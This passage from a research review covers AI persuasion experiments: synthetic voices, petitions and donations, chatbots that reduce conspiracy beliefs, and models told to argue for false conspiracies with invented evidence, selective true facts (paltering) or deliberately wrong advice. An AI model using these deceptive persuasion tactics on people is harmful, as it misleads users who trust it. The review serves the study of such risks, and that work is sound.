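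The study's main question was whether men's voices are more persuasive than women's. This is hard to test with human callers, because men and women may also choose different words, and even trained actors struggle to keep their manner of speaking constant. A language model can use the same prompt whether its synthetic voice sounds male or female.

*Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants first answered three questions about government spending on national defence and three about spending on aid to the poor. The researchers chose these topics because people tend to associate defence with men and care for the poor with women. They then randomly assigned each participant a topic and a voice, balancing the groups by gender and party.

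*Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Век, reports that the calls lasted two to three minutes. GPT-4o, speaking in one of 14 voices, asked for the participant's opinion and then gave several arguments for the opposite view. Participants knew beforehand that they would be talking to an AI, but the model did not mention it during the call.

On average, opinions moved towards the position that the model defended. Women who took the calls tended to change their minds more than men did, and people moved further on defence than on aid to the poor. Male and female voices were about equally persuasive overall, but *The Sound of Persuasion*, the researchers' summary, reports that female voices, unlike male ones, were less persuasive when they argued for a position that clashed with gender stereotypes. This finding comes from an exploratory analysis of subgroups, so it needs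 to be repeated before anyone relies on it.

The experiment is better evidence about the effects of different voices than about how far a phone call shifts opinions. As the researchers describe it, all 4,300 people talked to the model and were randomly assigned to voices and topics. To measure how far a spoken conversation shifts opinions, researchers also need a comparison group that has no conversation.

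In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) assigned 616 people in the UK either to talk to GPT-4o for about ten minutes or to record a short statement of their own views. The topic was whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough, with views rated on a scale from 0 to 10. The prompt told the model to maintain a position if it could but did not tell it to win the participant over, so this was not quite instructed persuasion.

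| What the model was told | Shift compared with the control group, on the 0 to 10 scale |
|---|---|
| Maintain that feminism has not gone far enough | 0.96 towards "not far enough" |
| Maintain that feminism has gone too far | 0.38 towards "too far" |
| No position | 0.37 towards "not far enough" |

Rescaled to 0 to 100, the largest shift is 9.6 points, almost the same as the average in the UK text study. This suggests that models remain persuasive when they speak. However, the result covers only one topic and one model, and no participants were assigned to have the same conversation in writing.

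The same model was more than twice as persuasive when defending "not far enough" as when defending "too far". One reason may be how it handled disagreement. In the transcripts, when participants disagreed with the model, it responded to their stated reasons in 83% of conversations if it was defending "not far enough", but in only 25% if it was defending "too far", when it more often changed the subject or hedged. Frantzi and colleagues suspect that the model argued badly for "too far" because that position went against its own leanings. They also allow for the simpler explanation that widely accepted arguments for "too far" may be harder to find.

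Speech might give a persuader an advantage that these experiments could not detect. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), who compared models with expert persuaders in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, warn that their results come from text alone. But they also cite earlier research in which political videos were only slightly more persuasive than the same content in writing.

### Petitions and donations

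A conversation can also lead people to act, and this effect can be large even when opinions barely change. In their first petition study, Hackenburg and colleagues used real petitions on subjects such as democratic reform and nuclear disarmament. People who had talked to the persuading model were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than people who had talked to a model about a neutral topic.

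The effects on opinion were smaller. Support for the petition rose by 0.15 standard deviations and support for the organisation by 0.18. If the standard deviation were 30 points, as in the worked example about cars in the city centre, a rise of 0.15 standard deviations would be 4.5 points on a slider, about half the average shift in the UK policy study.

One possible explanation is that a conversation can prompt people who already support a petition to sign it, without changing their minds. Persuading opponents seems to require different methods. Prompts that told the model to give information about the issue had relatively large effects on opinions but no such advantage for signatures. People who felt they had learned more also tended to change their opinions more, but were hardly more likely to sign.

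A campaign that tested its chatbot by asking people for their opinions could choose the wrong version for collecting signatures. Researchers who rely on the same test could underestimate how dangerous a model is, because a model with a low score on opinion questions might still be good at getting sympathisers to turn up, give money or sign a petition.

When Hackenburg and colleagues later tested donations to Save the Children, they told Claude Opus 4.6 to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, because information of that kind had worked well for the petitions. Out of a £1 bonus, participants gave an average of 17 pence more than people who had chatted with a model about something non-political (confidence interval 11 to 23 pence). So information can lead to action, as long as it is about what the action will accomplish.

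Both actions required little of participants. Signing took a minute or two, and the donation came out of a bonus they received for taking part. The researchers point out that models may be less effective at persuading people to make larger or repeated donations, or at influencing votes.

### Comparing the effect sizes

Put side by side, the results seem to disagree widely about how persuasive models are.

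| Experiment | Whose opinions | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| UK policy study, average | Everyone | 9.4 pp |
| UK policy study, average | People who disagreed at first | 15.2 pp |
| UK policy study, 500 conversations with the best predictions | Everyone | 15.9 pp |
| UK policy study, 500 conversations with the best predictions | People who disagreed at first | 26.1 pp |
| Elections in Canada and Poland | Opposition voters | about 10 pp |
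| US immigration and schools | People whose view the model argued against | about 2.5 to 4 pp |
| Support for UK petitions | Everyone | 0.15 SD |

Some of the disagreement comes from the units used to report the effects. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, had some participants have one openly persuasive conversation with a chatbot about an economic policy. It moved their attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, which Kalla also expresses as 21 percentage points on a question with two possible answers. On a slider with a standard deviation of 30, it would be about 11 points. The same effect could therefore be reported as a shift of either 11 or 21 points.

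Chen and colleagues also included supporters when they measured an effect of about 20 points on an immigration question. Comparing either number with the 9.4 points from the UK study would not establish that the American chatbots were twice as persuasive.

The size of the shift depends just as much on whose opinions a study counts. The results of the election experiments in Canada and Poland are almost identical to the UK average, but they cover people who supported the other side. The right comparison is with the 15.2-point shift among opponents in the UK study, and this comparison suggests that views of candidates are harder to change than views of policies.

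The gap between the two studies is also larger when we compare only participants who initially disagreed with the model's argument. Argyle and colleagues had GPT-4 argue against each participant's existing view on immigration or schools, and opinions moved by no more than about 4 points. In the UK study, participants who began as opponents moved about four times as far. That study had longer conversations, newer models and many issues that were less divisive, but we can't tell from the results how much each of these differences contributed.

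Differences between control groups probably explain less. The petition and donation experiments compared persuasion with a chat about something else, while the UK policy study only required that the control group have no persuasive conversation. A neutral chat is unlikely to change anyone's opinion of the pension age by several points, so this difference should matter little for effects of 10 points or more, though it could matter for an effect of 2 or 3 points.

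Even studies by the same team can be hard to compare. When Hackenburg and colleagues tested models against experts, they again recruited people through Prolific and measured agreement with British policies on three sliders. The models moved opinions by 13.9 points on average in the first two studies, almost as far as the most persuasive combinations had a year earlier. Most of the models were newer, but three other changes could each have raised the average without any improvement in the models. Every model now had the prompt that had worked best before, the conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the ten issues were ones on which experienced debaters had expected to be persuasive.

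## Can a model talk people out of conspiracy beliefs?

A conspiracy theory explains an important event as the secret plot of a powerful group. Psychologists have often treated belief in such theories as the standard example of an opinion that evidence can't change, so changing it is a harder test of persuasion than changing views on tax or pensions. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) reported in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* that a conversation of about eight minutes with GPT-4 Turbo reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by roughly 20% on average.

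### Why researchers expected debunking to fail

By past estimates, as many as half of Americans believe in a conspiracy theory. Popular explanations hold that these beliefs meet psychological needs, such as the need to feel in control, certain or special, which gives people a reason to keep believing whatever the evidence. Believers may also judge evidence by whether they like the conclusion (motivated reasoning), especially if their friends or their political side share the belief.

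*The efficacy of interventions in reducing belief in conspiracy theories* (O'Mahony, Brassil and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 25 studies of earlier attempts at debunking, with 7,179 participants in total, and found that most of the methods did not change conspiracy beliefs, although a few worked well.

Costello and colleagues suspected that earlier attempts to change conspiracy beliefs had used evidence that was too general. Committed believers often know a lot about their theory, and two people can believe the same one for different reasons. If someone doubts the official account of 9/11 because of the melting point of steel, a leaflet about how hard it is to keep a secret doesn't address that doubt. A language model can respond to the argument about steel and to whatever the next person raises.

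### The 2024 experiments

The two main experiments recruited Americans through CloudResearch, a company that supplies participants for online studies. Each session followed the same steps:

1. The participant described a conspiracy theory they found credible and, on the next page, the evidence or events that had convinced them.
2. GPT-4 Turbo restated the belief in one sentence. The participant rated their confidence in that sentence from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true).
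3. The software assigned the participant at random to a debunking conversation or to a control conversation about firefighters, the American medical system, or whether cats or dogs make better pets.
4. In the debunking conversation, the model received the participant's rating and explanation, along with an instruction to "very effectively persuade" them to give up the belief. They then exchanged messages for three rounds.
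5. The participant rated the same sentence again.

In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the debunking group than in the control group (confidence interval 13.8 to 19.7). That experiment began with a list of fifteen well-known conspiracy theories, which might have suggested ideas to participants. The second experiment left out the list and blocked copying and pasting, which made it harder for participants to have a chatbot write their answers. The difference was 12.3 points (10.1 to 14.7). In a further sample of less attentive participants, it was 11.0 points.

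The 20% in the headlines is a relative reduction. A person whose belief falls from 80 to 64 has moved 16 points, a 20% reduction, and still thinks the theory is probably true. In the first experiment, 27.4% of the debunking group ended below the midpoint of the scale, meaning they thought their theory was more likely false than true, compared with 2.4% of the control group.

In standard deviations, the effects were 1.15 and 0.79, compared with an average of 0.16 in a meta-analysis of related interventions that the paper cites. This comparison exaggerates the chatbot's advantage, because the experiments only analysed people who rated their belief at 50 or above, which narrowed the spread of first ratings to a standard deviation of about 15 points. If the standard deviation had been 30, as in the worked example about cars in the city centre, the same shifts would have been 0.56 and 0.41, which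 are still large effects for one conversation.

Belief fell even in recent, consequential theories, by 10.6 points among people who thought fraud had decided the 2020 US presidential election and by 11.8 among those with a theory about COVID-19. Among people who called their theory extremely important to their view of the world, the effect was only 5.8 points, with an interval from 0.3 to 11.4. Belief in the listed conspiracy theories that the conversation had not covered also fell, by about 3 points.

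To check whether the model was making things up, the team hired a professional fact-checker, who assessed 128 claims from a selection of conversations and rated 127 as true and one as misleading. Of the participants, 1.2% had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret mind-control experiments. The model was also instructed to argue against these, but belief in them did not fall significantly. The estimated effect for true conspiracies is very imprecise because so few people named one, though it did differ significantly from the effect for the other conspiracy theories.

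The strictest version of the psychological theories predicts almost no change in belief, so these results count against it. They are consistent with a weaker version, in which people might adopt a conspiracy theory because it meets a need and still lose some confidence in it when they meet a good counterargument. Responding to arguments can also lead people away from the truth. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found that models told to argue for a conspiracy theory can raise belief in it.

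### Problems with the published data

In 2026, *Science* issued an expression of concern about the 2024 paper, which it had published. Journals use these notices to alert readers to possible problems while they investigate. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* lists two. The analysis had not applied the participant screening rules as the paper described them, and an error in merging code had left stray rows in the public dataset.

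The researchers had reported the problems to the journal themselves, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. In September 2026 they added corrected data to their public archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The main analyses now cover 2,044 believers instead of 2,190, about 7% fewer, and the average reduction in belief is still about 20%. The correction also limits the analysis of people's intention to join a protest to one part of the second experiment. The original paper had found no significant effect on that intention.

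The main result has support beyond the faulty dataset. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced it in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College. The original team also repeated the experiment with new participants as part of *Just the Facts*. That paper reports two experiments with 2,193 Americans in total, the first with GPT-4 and the second with GPT-5.2.

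### Could the ratings have fallen anyway?

Regression to the mean could inflate the apparent effect of debunking in these experiments, because they include only people whose first rating is at or above the midpoint. The control group was selected the same way, so its ratings show how much belief falls without debunking. In the second experiment of *Just the Facts*, belief fell from 80.6 to 79.2 in the control group and from 80.5 to 65.9 after the debunking conversation. About a tenth of the fall would therefore have happened without debunking.

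Another objection is that people write down their reasons for a belief just before they first rate it. Doing so might make them feel surer for a few minutes, and part of the later fall would then be a return to normal. It might also expose gaps they had not noticed. Control participants write down their reasons too, so comparing the groups removes any rise that would have faded anyway. Costello and colleagues tested the order directly by having 137 people rate their belief before elaborating on it. Belief in this group fell by 10.3 points, compared with 10.9 under the usual order. The group's first ratings were 2.0 points higher than the standard group's, a difference that chance could easily explain.

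The sentence that participants rate can also contain their own evidence, as in "NASA staged the moon landing, as the waving flag shows". A participant who learns why the flag seemed to wave might lower the rating but remain just as sure that NASA staged the landing. To check this, for 164 participants the researchers told the summarising model to leave out specific evidence. If people had only been giving up particular reasons, ratings should have fallen less in this group. They fell by 13.3 points, slightly more than in the standard group.

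The 2024 data offer another way to check whether the wording mattered. In that study, 303 participants described a theory that closely resembled one of the fifteen on the opening list, and they had rated the listed version in the same fixed wording before and after the conversation. On those ratings, belief fell 12.0 points more than in the control group, with an interval from 7.5 to 16.6.

Some people also use the slider carelessly. Dollman (2025), in *Debunkbot Analysis*, examined ratings from a public website where visitors can try a version of the debunking chatbot. The most common pair of ratings, given by 9% of visitors, was 100 before the chat and 100 after. Another 3% gave 50 both times, and some of them may never have moved the slider, which starts at 50. Answers like these record no change, so they would make a real effect look smaller.

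### Removing one ingredient at a time

A debunking conversation contains facts, but it is also polite, long and tailored to one person, and it comes from a machine that the instructions describe as neutral. Any of these features might lower belief. Comparing conversations that happened to contain many facts with those that happened to contain few would not show whether the facts were responsible. A participant who writes a careful explanation may get a more detailed reply and may also be more open to evidence, in which case an effect of open-mindedness would look like an effect of the facts.

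The first experiment in *Just the Facts* avoids this problem by randomly assigning 1,290 people to different versions of the conversation. The standard version followed the 2024 design, and each of the others changed one feature. If belief falls much less when a feature is removed, the removal must be the cause, unless the groups happened to differ by chance. If belief falls just as far, people did not need that feature to change their minds.

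The table shows the average fall in belief and, after adjusting for first ratings, how much it differed from the fall in the standard version. The ranges in the last column are 95% credible intervals, meaning the true difference probably lies within them.

| Version of the conversation | Fall in belief (95% confidence interval) | Difference from standard (95% credible interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 (8.7 to 13.1) | |
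| Model informs instead of persuading | 11.6 (7.9 to 15.3) | +0.6 (−3.7 to 4.9) |
| Model persuades without facts or reasoning | 3.8 (1.4 to 6.3) | −7.2 (−11.4 to −2.8) |
| Model keeps its replies short | 13.8 (9.6 to 18.1) | +2.7 (−1.5 to 6.9) |
| Participant knows that the model will try to persuade | 9.1 (5.7 to 12.5) | −1.8 (−6.1 to 2.5) |
| Participant expects a debate | 11.9 (8.0 to 15.7) | +0.7 (−3.6 to 4.9) |

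Only removing facts and reasoning clearly weakened the effect. Belief then fell about a third as much as in the standard conversation. The true share is probably smaller, because this experiment had no control group and every figure in the middle column therefore includes some drift. Subtracting the 1.4 points by which the control group moved in the second experiment leaves a fall of 2.4 points without facts and 9.5 points with them, which lowers the share to about a quarter.

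In the informing version, the prompt told the model to give accurate information about the evidence and to explain which of the participant's claims were true or false, but did not ask it to change anyone's mind. By this report's definition that is not instructed persuasion, yet belief fell about as far as when the model was told to persuade. The model also did much less to build rapport in this version and in the version with short replies, so friendliness was probably not essential. Conversation probably wasn't either, since the single tailored message kept most of the effect.

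#### What the version without facts changed

The prompt for this version forbade rationality, critical thinking and alternative explanations as well as counterevidence. It largely kept facts out of the conversations. The model made an average of 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. But because the prompt also removed reasoning, the experiment can't show whether information or reasoning mattered more.

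In place of evidence, the model told more stories and drew more analogies, and in 91% of its first messages it asked participants to think about the people affected by the event, such as the victims of 9/11. A person who believes the government was behind the attacks may already feel that they are standing up for the victims, and could find this request irritating. The comparison is therefore between arguing from evidence and arguing from stories and sympathy, and part of the gap could come from the second approach working worse than saying little.

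The participants' own explanations also suggest that evidence persuaded them. When Costello and colleagues asked participants whose belief had fallen what had persuaded them, the participants mostly mentioned facts and logic that addressed their own claims. Few mentioned the model's expertise or trustworthiness. These explanations are weaker evidence than the random assignment, because people are not always good judges of why they changed their minds and it is flattering to say that facts convinced them.

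#### Deference to a neutral machine

In the standard version, the instructions called the AI "neutral and non-judgmental", although its prompt told it to persuade. Participants might have deferred to it because they thought it was impartial. If so, telling them beforehand that the AI would try to change their mind should have weakened the effect a lot, but belief fell by only 1.8 points less. This version also helps test whether people lower their ratings to please the researchers. The warning told participants which answer would please the researchers, but their ratings did not fall further. The test is not conclusive, because the warning may also have made some people more resistant, and the two reactions could have cancelled out.

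The conversation seems to work better on people who trust AI, but it also substantially reduced belief among those who don't trust it much. Across the second experiment and the two from 2024, belief fell by 17.4 points among people with high trust in AI (one standard deviation above the average) and by 10.7 points among those with low trust (one standard deviation below).

Other experiments have changed who participants think they are talking to. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the conversations also reduce belief when people take the AI for a human, and *Just the Facts* describes the two reductions as comparable. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* describes a similar experiment with Claude Sonnet 4, in which the summary of the participant's belief was delayed to make the supposed human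 more believable. The paper concludes that chatbots reduce such beliefs despite, rather than because of, being perceived as AI.

#### What the experiment could have missed

Each altered version had between 127 and 164 participants, compared with 333 in the standard one. With samples this small, the experiment could reliably detect a loss only if it was at least about 53% to 63% of the standard effect, so it could easily have missed an ingredient that contributed a quarter of it. The researchers calculate a probability of at least 97% that every version except the one without facts kept half the effect or more. This supports the claim that none of the other ingredients is necessary for a large reduction in belief, though they may still contribute to it. The result for disclosure is the least secure, since its interval just includes a loss of more than half.

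Removing one feature at a time can also miss features that substitute for each other. If either an apparently neutral source or a friendly tone were enough to make people listen, removing one would change nothing because the other would remain. Only removing both at once would show that they matter, and *Just the Facts* did not test combinations. This problem does not affect the finding about evidence, because removing evidence weakened the effect even though the rest of the set-up stayed the same.

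### Who the results are about

*Just the Facts* analyzed 1,290 of the 3,988 people who entered its first experiment. Of those left out, 1,828 had not described a conspiracy theory they believed, 297 failed the attention check or never reached it, 163 left before the conversation, and 96 rated their belief below 50. Most of the rest had talked to other models in a pilot or taken part twice. Only 38 people started the conversation but never gave a second rating, and they were spread fairly evenly across the versions.

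Nearly all this screening used what people did before the conversation, so it should not have biased the comparison between versions, but it does limit whom the result describes. The average fall in belief applies to people who already leaned towards a conspiracy theory and could explain it coherently in writing, because an earlier writing test had excluded those who couldn't or wouldn't. It does not estimate the chatbot's effect on the public as a whole, many of whom hold no such belief.

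The believers in the sample were also unusually well educated. Across both experiments, 56% had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 36% of American adults aged 25 and over. The believers were still somewhat less educated, more religious and more Republican than the people who named no theory. These differences are less worrying because the effect did not vary reliably with education, religion or party. The second experiment defined conspiracy theories loosely enough to include sightings of mythical creatures and other paranormal beliefs, so some participants may have become slightly less confident in a paranormal belief rather than a conspiracy theory.

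The effect also appeared smaller for beliefs that people considered important or that their friends and family shared. In the second experiment, it was 9.8 points among people who called their theory very or extremely important and 14.7 among the rest, though that difference could be due to chance. Among the quarter of participants whose friends and family most widely shared the belief, the effect was 7.3 points. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues report in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* that the method also works on theories rooted in centuries of religious and ethnic prejudice.

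Participants in these experiments signed up for a paid survey without knowing that it concerned conspiracy theories, so the researchers did not attract only people who were eager to argue or ready to be convinced. The public website drew a very different group. Dollman found more visitors with a doctorate than with only a high school diploma, and 68% leaned Democratic. After the conversation, 61% were less certain of their theory, 23% were unchanged and 17% were more certain, but without a control group we can't tell how much of the change the chatbot caused.

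Neither kind of recruitment is likely to reach people who organise their social lives around a conspiracy theory. Costello and colleagues say they have not yet tested active members of conspiracy groups, and they doubt that many entrenched believers would choose to talk to a debunking chatbot.

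## What happens when the model is allowed to deceive?

In the 2024 debunking study, the model argued against conspiracy theories, and a fact-checker found almost nothing false in the replies they checked. In later experiments, researchers told models to argue for false claims, often with permission to invent evidence, and participants' beliefs moved about as far in the wrong direction as in the right one.

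### Permission, instructions and false positions

Experiments on deception often combine set-ups that answer different questions. In one set-up, the prompt allows the model to make things up but doesn't require it to, as in Anthropic's "deceptive" prompt of 2024. This shows how persuasive a model can be when its prompt doesn't require it to be truthful, but it can't show whether the lies made it more persuasive.

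Researchers can measure how much fabrication adds to a model's persuasiveness by randomly assigning whether to tell the model to use invented information and changing nothing else. The test only works if the instruction leads the model to make clearly more false statements than it otherwise would.

Researchers can also give a model a false position to defend, such as the claim that NASA staged the moon landing. The model can argue for it without making any false statements, for example by pointing out that the flag seemed to wave. Comparing false positions with true ones shows whether people are harder to persuade of something untrue when the model argues equally hard for both.

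### Arguing for a conspiracy theory

Costello and colleagues compared AI persuasion for and against conspiracy theories in four experiments with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They recruited people who were undecided, because any difference between convincing sceptics and dissuading believers could have come from the people rather than the arguments. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and explained the reasons for and against believing it. A language model checked that the answer expressed real uncertainty, and only people who then rated their belief between 25 and 75 out of 100 could continue. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

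The software then randomly assigned participants to a model that argued for their theory (bunking) or against it (debunking). In three of the four experiments, the prompts for both directions allowed the model to invent evidence. In the fourth, which used GPT-4o, the prompts required accurate arguments.

| Model | Change in belief after bunking | Change in belief after debunking | False claims when bunking |
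|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o as sold | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, accurate arguments only | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

The version of GPT-4o without safeguards came from FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation that had retrained the model to refuse almost nothing. The retraining turned out to be unnecessary, since the ordinary version argued for the conspiracy theory in 97% of the bunking conversations and had about the same effect. For both versions, the difference between bunking and debunking was small enough to be due to chance.

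These experiments had no control group, because in earlier studies people who chatted about unrelated subjects hardly changed their beliefs. If beliefs drifted by a point or two anyway, each figure in the table would be slightly off. But the drift would affect both groups alike, so it can't explain the gap of about 25 points between the people GPT-4o bunked and the people it debunked.

With the unrestricted GPT-4o, the bunking and debunking groups moved by the same amount on average, but 16% of the debunking group moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of the bunking group. Costello and colleagues suggest that the truth may be better at producing large changes of mind. However, some of the difference could come from the scale. The average starting point was 55, and someone who starts at 65 can fall by 40 points but can't rise by 40.

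People who trusted AI changed their views more in both directions, while those who used it often changed theirs less. Politics, religion and age made no reliable difference.

### Ratings, corrections and posts

People rated the model more favorably when it misled them. In the experiment with the unrestricted GPT-4o, the bunking group rated its arguments as stronger than the debunking group did (4.11 out of 5, against 3.84) and reported hearing more that was new to them. Their trust in AI also rose slightly more, and they did not rate the model as more biased. Ratings of the ordinary GPT-4o were similar, but the difference in trust between the groups was not statistically significant. According to one sentence in the paper, the debunking model was rated higher across all four experiments combined. This conflicts with the separate results and the paper's conclusion, so it may be an error.

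The participants had chosen theories that they found partly credible. A preference for a model that supported their hunch over one that disputed it may be enough to explain the ratings. Whatever the reason, users' satisfaction with a chatbot is a poor way to detect deception.

After the bunking conversation, participants read that the AI had probably given them false information. They then talked to a new instance of GPT-4o, which had the full transcript and rebutted the false claims one by one. In the experiment with the unrestricted model, this correction lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the bunking. One participant thought that the government might be spraying chemicals from aeroplanes to control people's behaviour. That participant's belief rose from 49 to 99 after the bunking and fell to 10 after the correction.

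This result is encouraging, but the conditions were close to ideal. The correction came within minutes, addressed the exact claims participants had just read, and followed an admission that the first model had misled them. Participants who had just confirmed that they understood this may also have felt they were expected to give a lower rating. People who use a deceptive chatbot outside a study usually get no such correction.

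In the experiment with newer models, participants also wrote an imaginary social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they were to share it. After debunking, the share who would probably post something in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post something against it rose by 22.2. Bunking had a much smaller effect, raising the share who would post in favour by 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, both just short of statistical significance, and by an unreliable 4 points with Gemini.

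People who had become more convinced of a theory were still reluctant to promote it. Costello and colleagues think people may be more careful when a false statement could damage their reputation. If this reluctance also holds on real platforms, false beliefs acquired from a chatbot would spread less than the changes in belief suggest. The researchers did not test real posts, to avoid putting more conspiracy theories online.

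### Restricting the model to accurate information

To test how much the invented evidence mattered, Costello and colleagues gave 818 people a version of GPT-4o whose prompt still told it to persuade, but only with accurate and truthful arguments. Bunking then raised belief by 4.6 points instead of 11.9, while debunking worked about as well as before.

Part of the loss came from the roughly 15% of bunking conversations in which the model failed to argue for the theory as instructed. Often it started listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief in these conversations fell by 14.4 points. When the model did argue for the theory, belief rose by nearly 8 points, which is 64% of the ordinary model's effect. The paper attributes the loss mainly to the model's failure to comply, but by these figures weaker arguments account for slightly more than half of it.

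The comparison is less secure than one within a single experiment because the researchers recruited this group separately, and its members were about ten years younger on average than those who talked to the ordinary GPT-4o. The researchers also did not preregister the study. But debunking had nearly the same effect in both groups, so it is unlikely that one was simply easier to persuade.

A model can mislead people without lying by choosing true but suggestive facts and leaving out context, a tactic called paltering. Even when the prompt allowed GPT-4o to make things up, most of its claims were accurate. The most accurate quarter of its bunking conversations still raised belief by 10.7 points in one experiment and 11.5 in the other. Checking each statement would therefore catch only some of the deception.

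GPT-5.2 argued for the conspiracy theory in only 21.4% of the bunking conversations, even though its prompt allowed it to invent evidence and no special prompt told it to resist. It argued against the theory in 62.5% and refused outright in 15.6%. Participants' belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points on average, and only 3.6% of the model's claims were false.

The other companies' models complied in 88% to 97% of conversations under the same instructions. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* tested slightly older models with a different method and found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused 15% to 20% of requests to argue for conspiracy theories or for undermining human control, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request. GPT-5.2 shows that a company can build a capable model that mostly won't promote conspiracy theories, but its refusals offer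 little protection as long as a propagandist can switch to a competitor's model.

### Telling a model to fabricate

As part of the UK study of about 77,000 people, Hackenburg and colleagues told Llama 3.1 405B, a large model that anyone can download, to use made-up information. Compared with the same model under their usual prompt for facts and evidence, the share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points. Persuasion fell by 0.7 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

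This result is compatible with the conspiracy experiments, where a prompt that reduced false claims also reduced persuasion. One reason is that the instruction to fabricate raised the share of false claims by only 2.5 percentage points, which would be one extra false claim in every four conversations if each contained ten claims. At that rate, even very persuasive lies would hardly change average persuasion. The accuracy prompt in the conspiracy study had a much larger effect, reducing the share of false claims from 22.8% to 5.9%.

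The positions being argued were also different. Plenty of true statements support higher taxes or a later pension age, so adding invented ones may not help, whereas someone arguing that the moon landing was a hoax has fewer true statements to use. The effect of the accuracy prompt fits this explanation, because it weakened the arguments for conspiracy theories but left the arguments against them about as strong as before.

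Neither study shows that lies are more persuasive than true statements. In the UK study, the more persuasive set-ups tended to be less accurate, but after accounting for the total number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues found no evidence that false claims added to persuasion. Of the three newer models that usually argued for the conspiracy theory as instructed, Claude had the largest bunking effect and by far the lowest share of false claims, but three models are too few to establish a pattern. The conspiracy experiments do show that a model can persuade people of something false, whether or not it needs many lies.

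### Advice from a model that is often wrong

In all these experiments, people met the persuader once and had no way to find out whether it was reliable. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants ask the same adviser five times. An earlier quiz study compared truthful and deceptive persuaders but did not test how people respond to a persuader's track record.

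Participants first answered 30 questions about science, logic, probability and general knowledge, each with two possible answers, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5 for up to five minutes each. The prompt assigned the model an answer to defend and allowed it to give false information. The participants knew only that they were talking to "an advisor" who might not always be correct.

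In the first four conversations, the model defended the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer, and the researchers counted how many people switched. The researchers told only some participants the correct answer after each conversation.

| Participants and question in the last conversation | Correct answers shown? | Switched after four correct recommendations | Switched after four wrong recommendations |
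|---|---|---|---|
| 123 students, a question they were unsure about | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 128 students, a question they were unsure about | No | 90% | 89% |
| Students confident of a correct answer | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Students confident of a correct answer | No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, the model's track record made no reliable difference. After being wrong four times in a row, it still persuaded nearly nine out of ten people on a question they were unsure about. The 10-point gap in the last row could easily be due to chance. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% of the unsure students would have switched anyway, compared with about 3% of the confident ones.

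Feedback helped only somewhat. Students who had just seen the model get four questions wrong rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but 61% of them still followed it on a question they were unsure about. They also could not tell why it was wrong, and considered honest mistakes and an instruction to mislead them about equally likely. In fact, the model could have answered correctly but had been prompted to mislead them. This distinction matters outside a quiz because it makes sense to check the answers more carefully when an adviser makes mistakes, but to stop asking an adviser who is working against you.

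The experiment with confident students assigned feedback at random, so its rows are the most directly comparable. After four correct recommendations, the model talked 67% of students who had seen the correct answers out of a right answer, compared with 38% of those who hadn't. This suggests that a confirmed record of accuracy can make a later falsehood more effective. However, in a further experiment with GPT-5 and adults from Prolific, a model with a perfect record persuaded 83% of people in the first conversation and 90% in the last, a difference that could be due to chance. People seemed to start with high trust in the model and to lose it only when they saw the model fail.

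Jones and colleagues also tested whether models are more persuasive when they argue for the truth. Across the first and last conversations of all four experiments, the models succeeded 81% of the time when they argued for the right answer and 71% when they argued for the wrong one. The gap was about 1 point for participants who were 50% confident and about 17 points for those who were 90% confident, mainly because people who were confident and right were hard to persuade. The truth helped least when people were unsure, as they tend to be when they ask a chatbot a question.

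False answers were also harder for the models to defend. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 together conceded in 8% of the conversations in which they had to argue for a wrong answer, but in only 1 of the 1,467 in which they had the right one. Almost half of these concessions concerned one puzzle, which asks when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day and reaches full size on day 10 was half that size. The answer is day 9, and it is difficult to keep arguing for day 5. GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations, partly because the researchers had by then removed the hardest questions.

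When models that were allowed to lie defended a wrong answer, 94% of conversations contained a false statement, and misleading statements almost never appeared without false ones. In the conspiracy study, GPT-4o turned to selective truths when its prompt prohibited lies. A rule against false statements may therefore lead models to mislead people in ways that are harder to detect.

The students had no money at stake, and few people care deeply about sourdough, so they might be more careful when the answers matter to them. People who ask chatbots for advice on health or careers also rarely get immediate, authoritative feedback, so the conditions without feedback are probably closer to that kind of use.

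### Google DeepMind's manipulation studies

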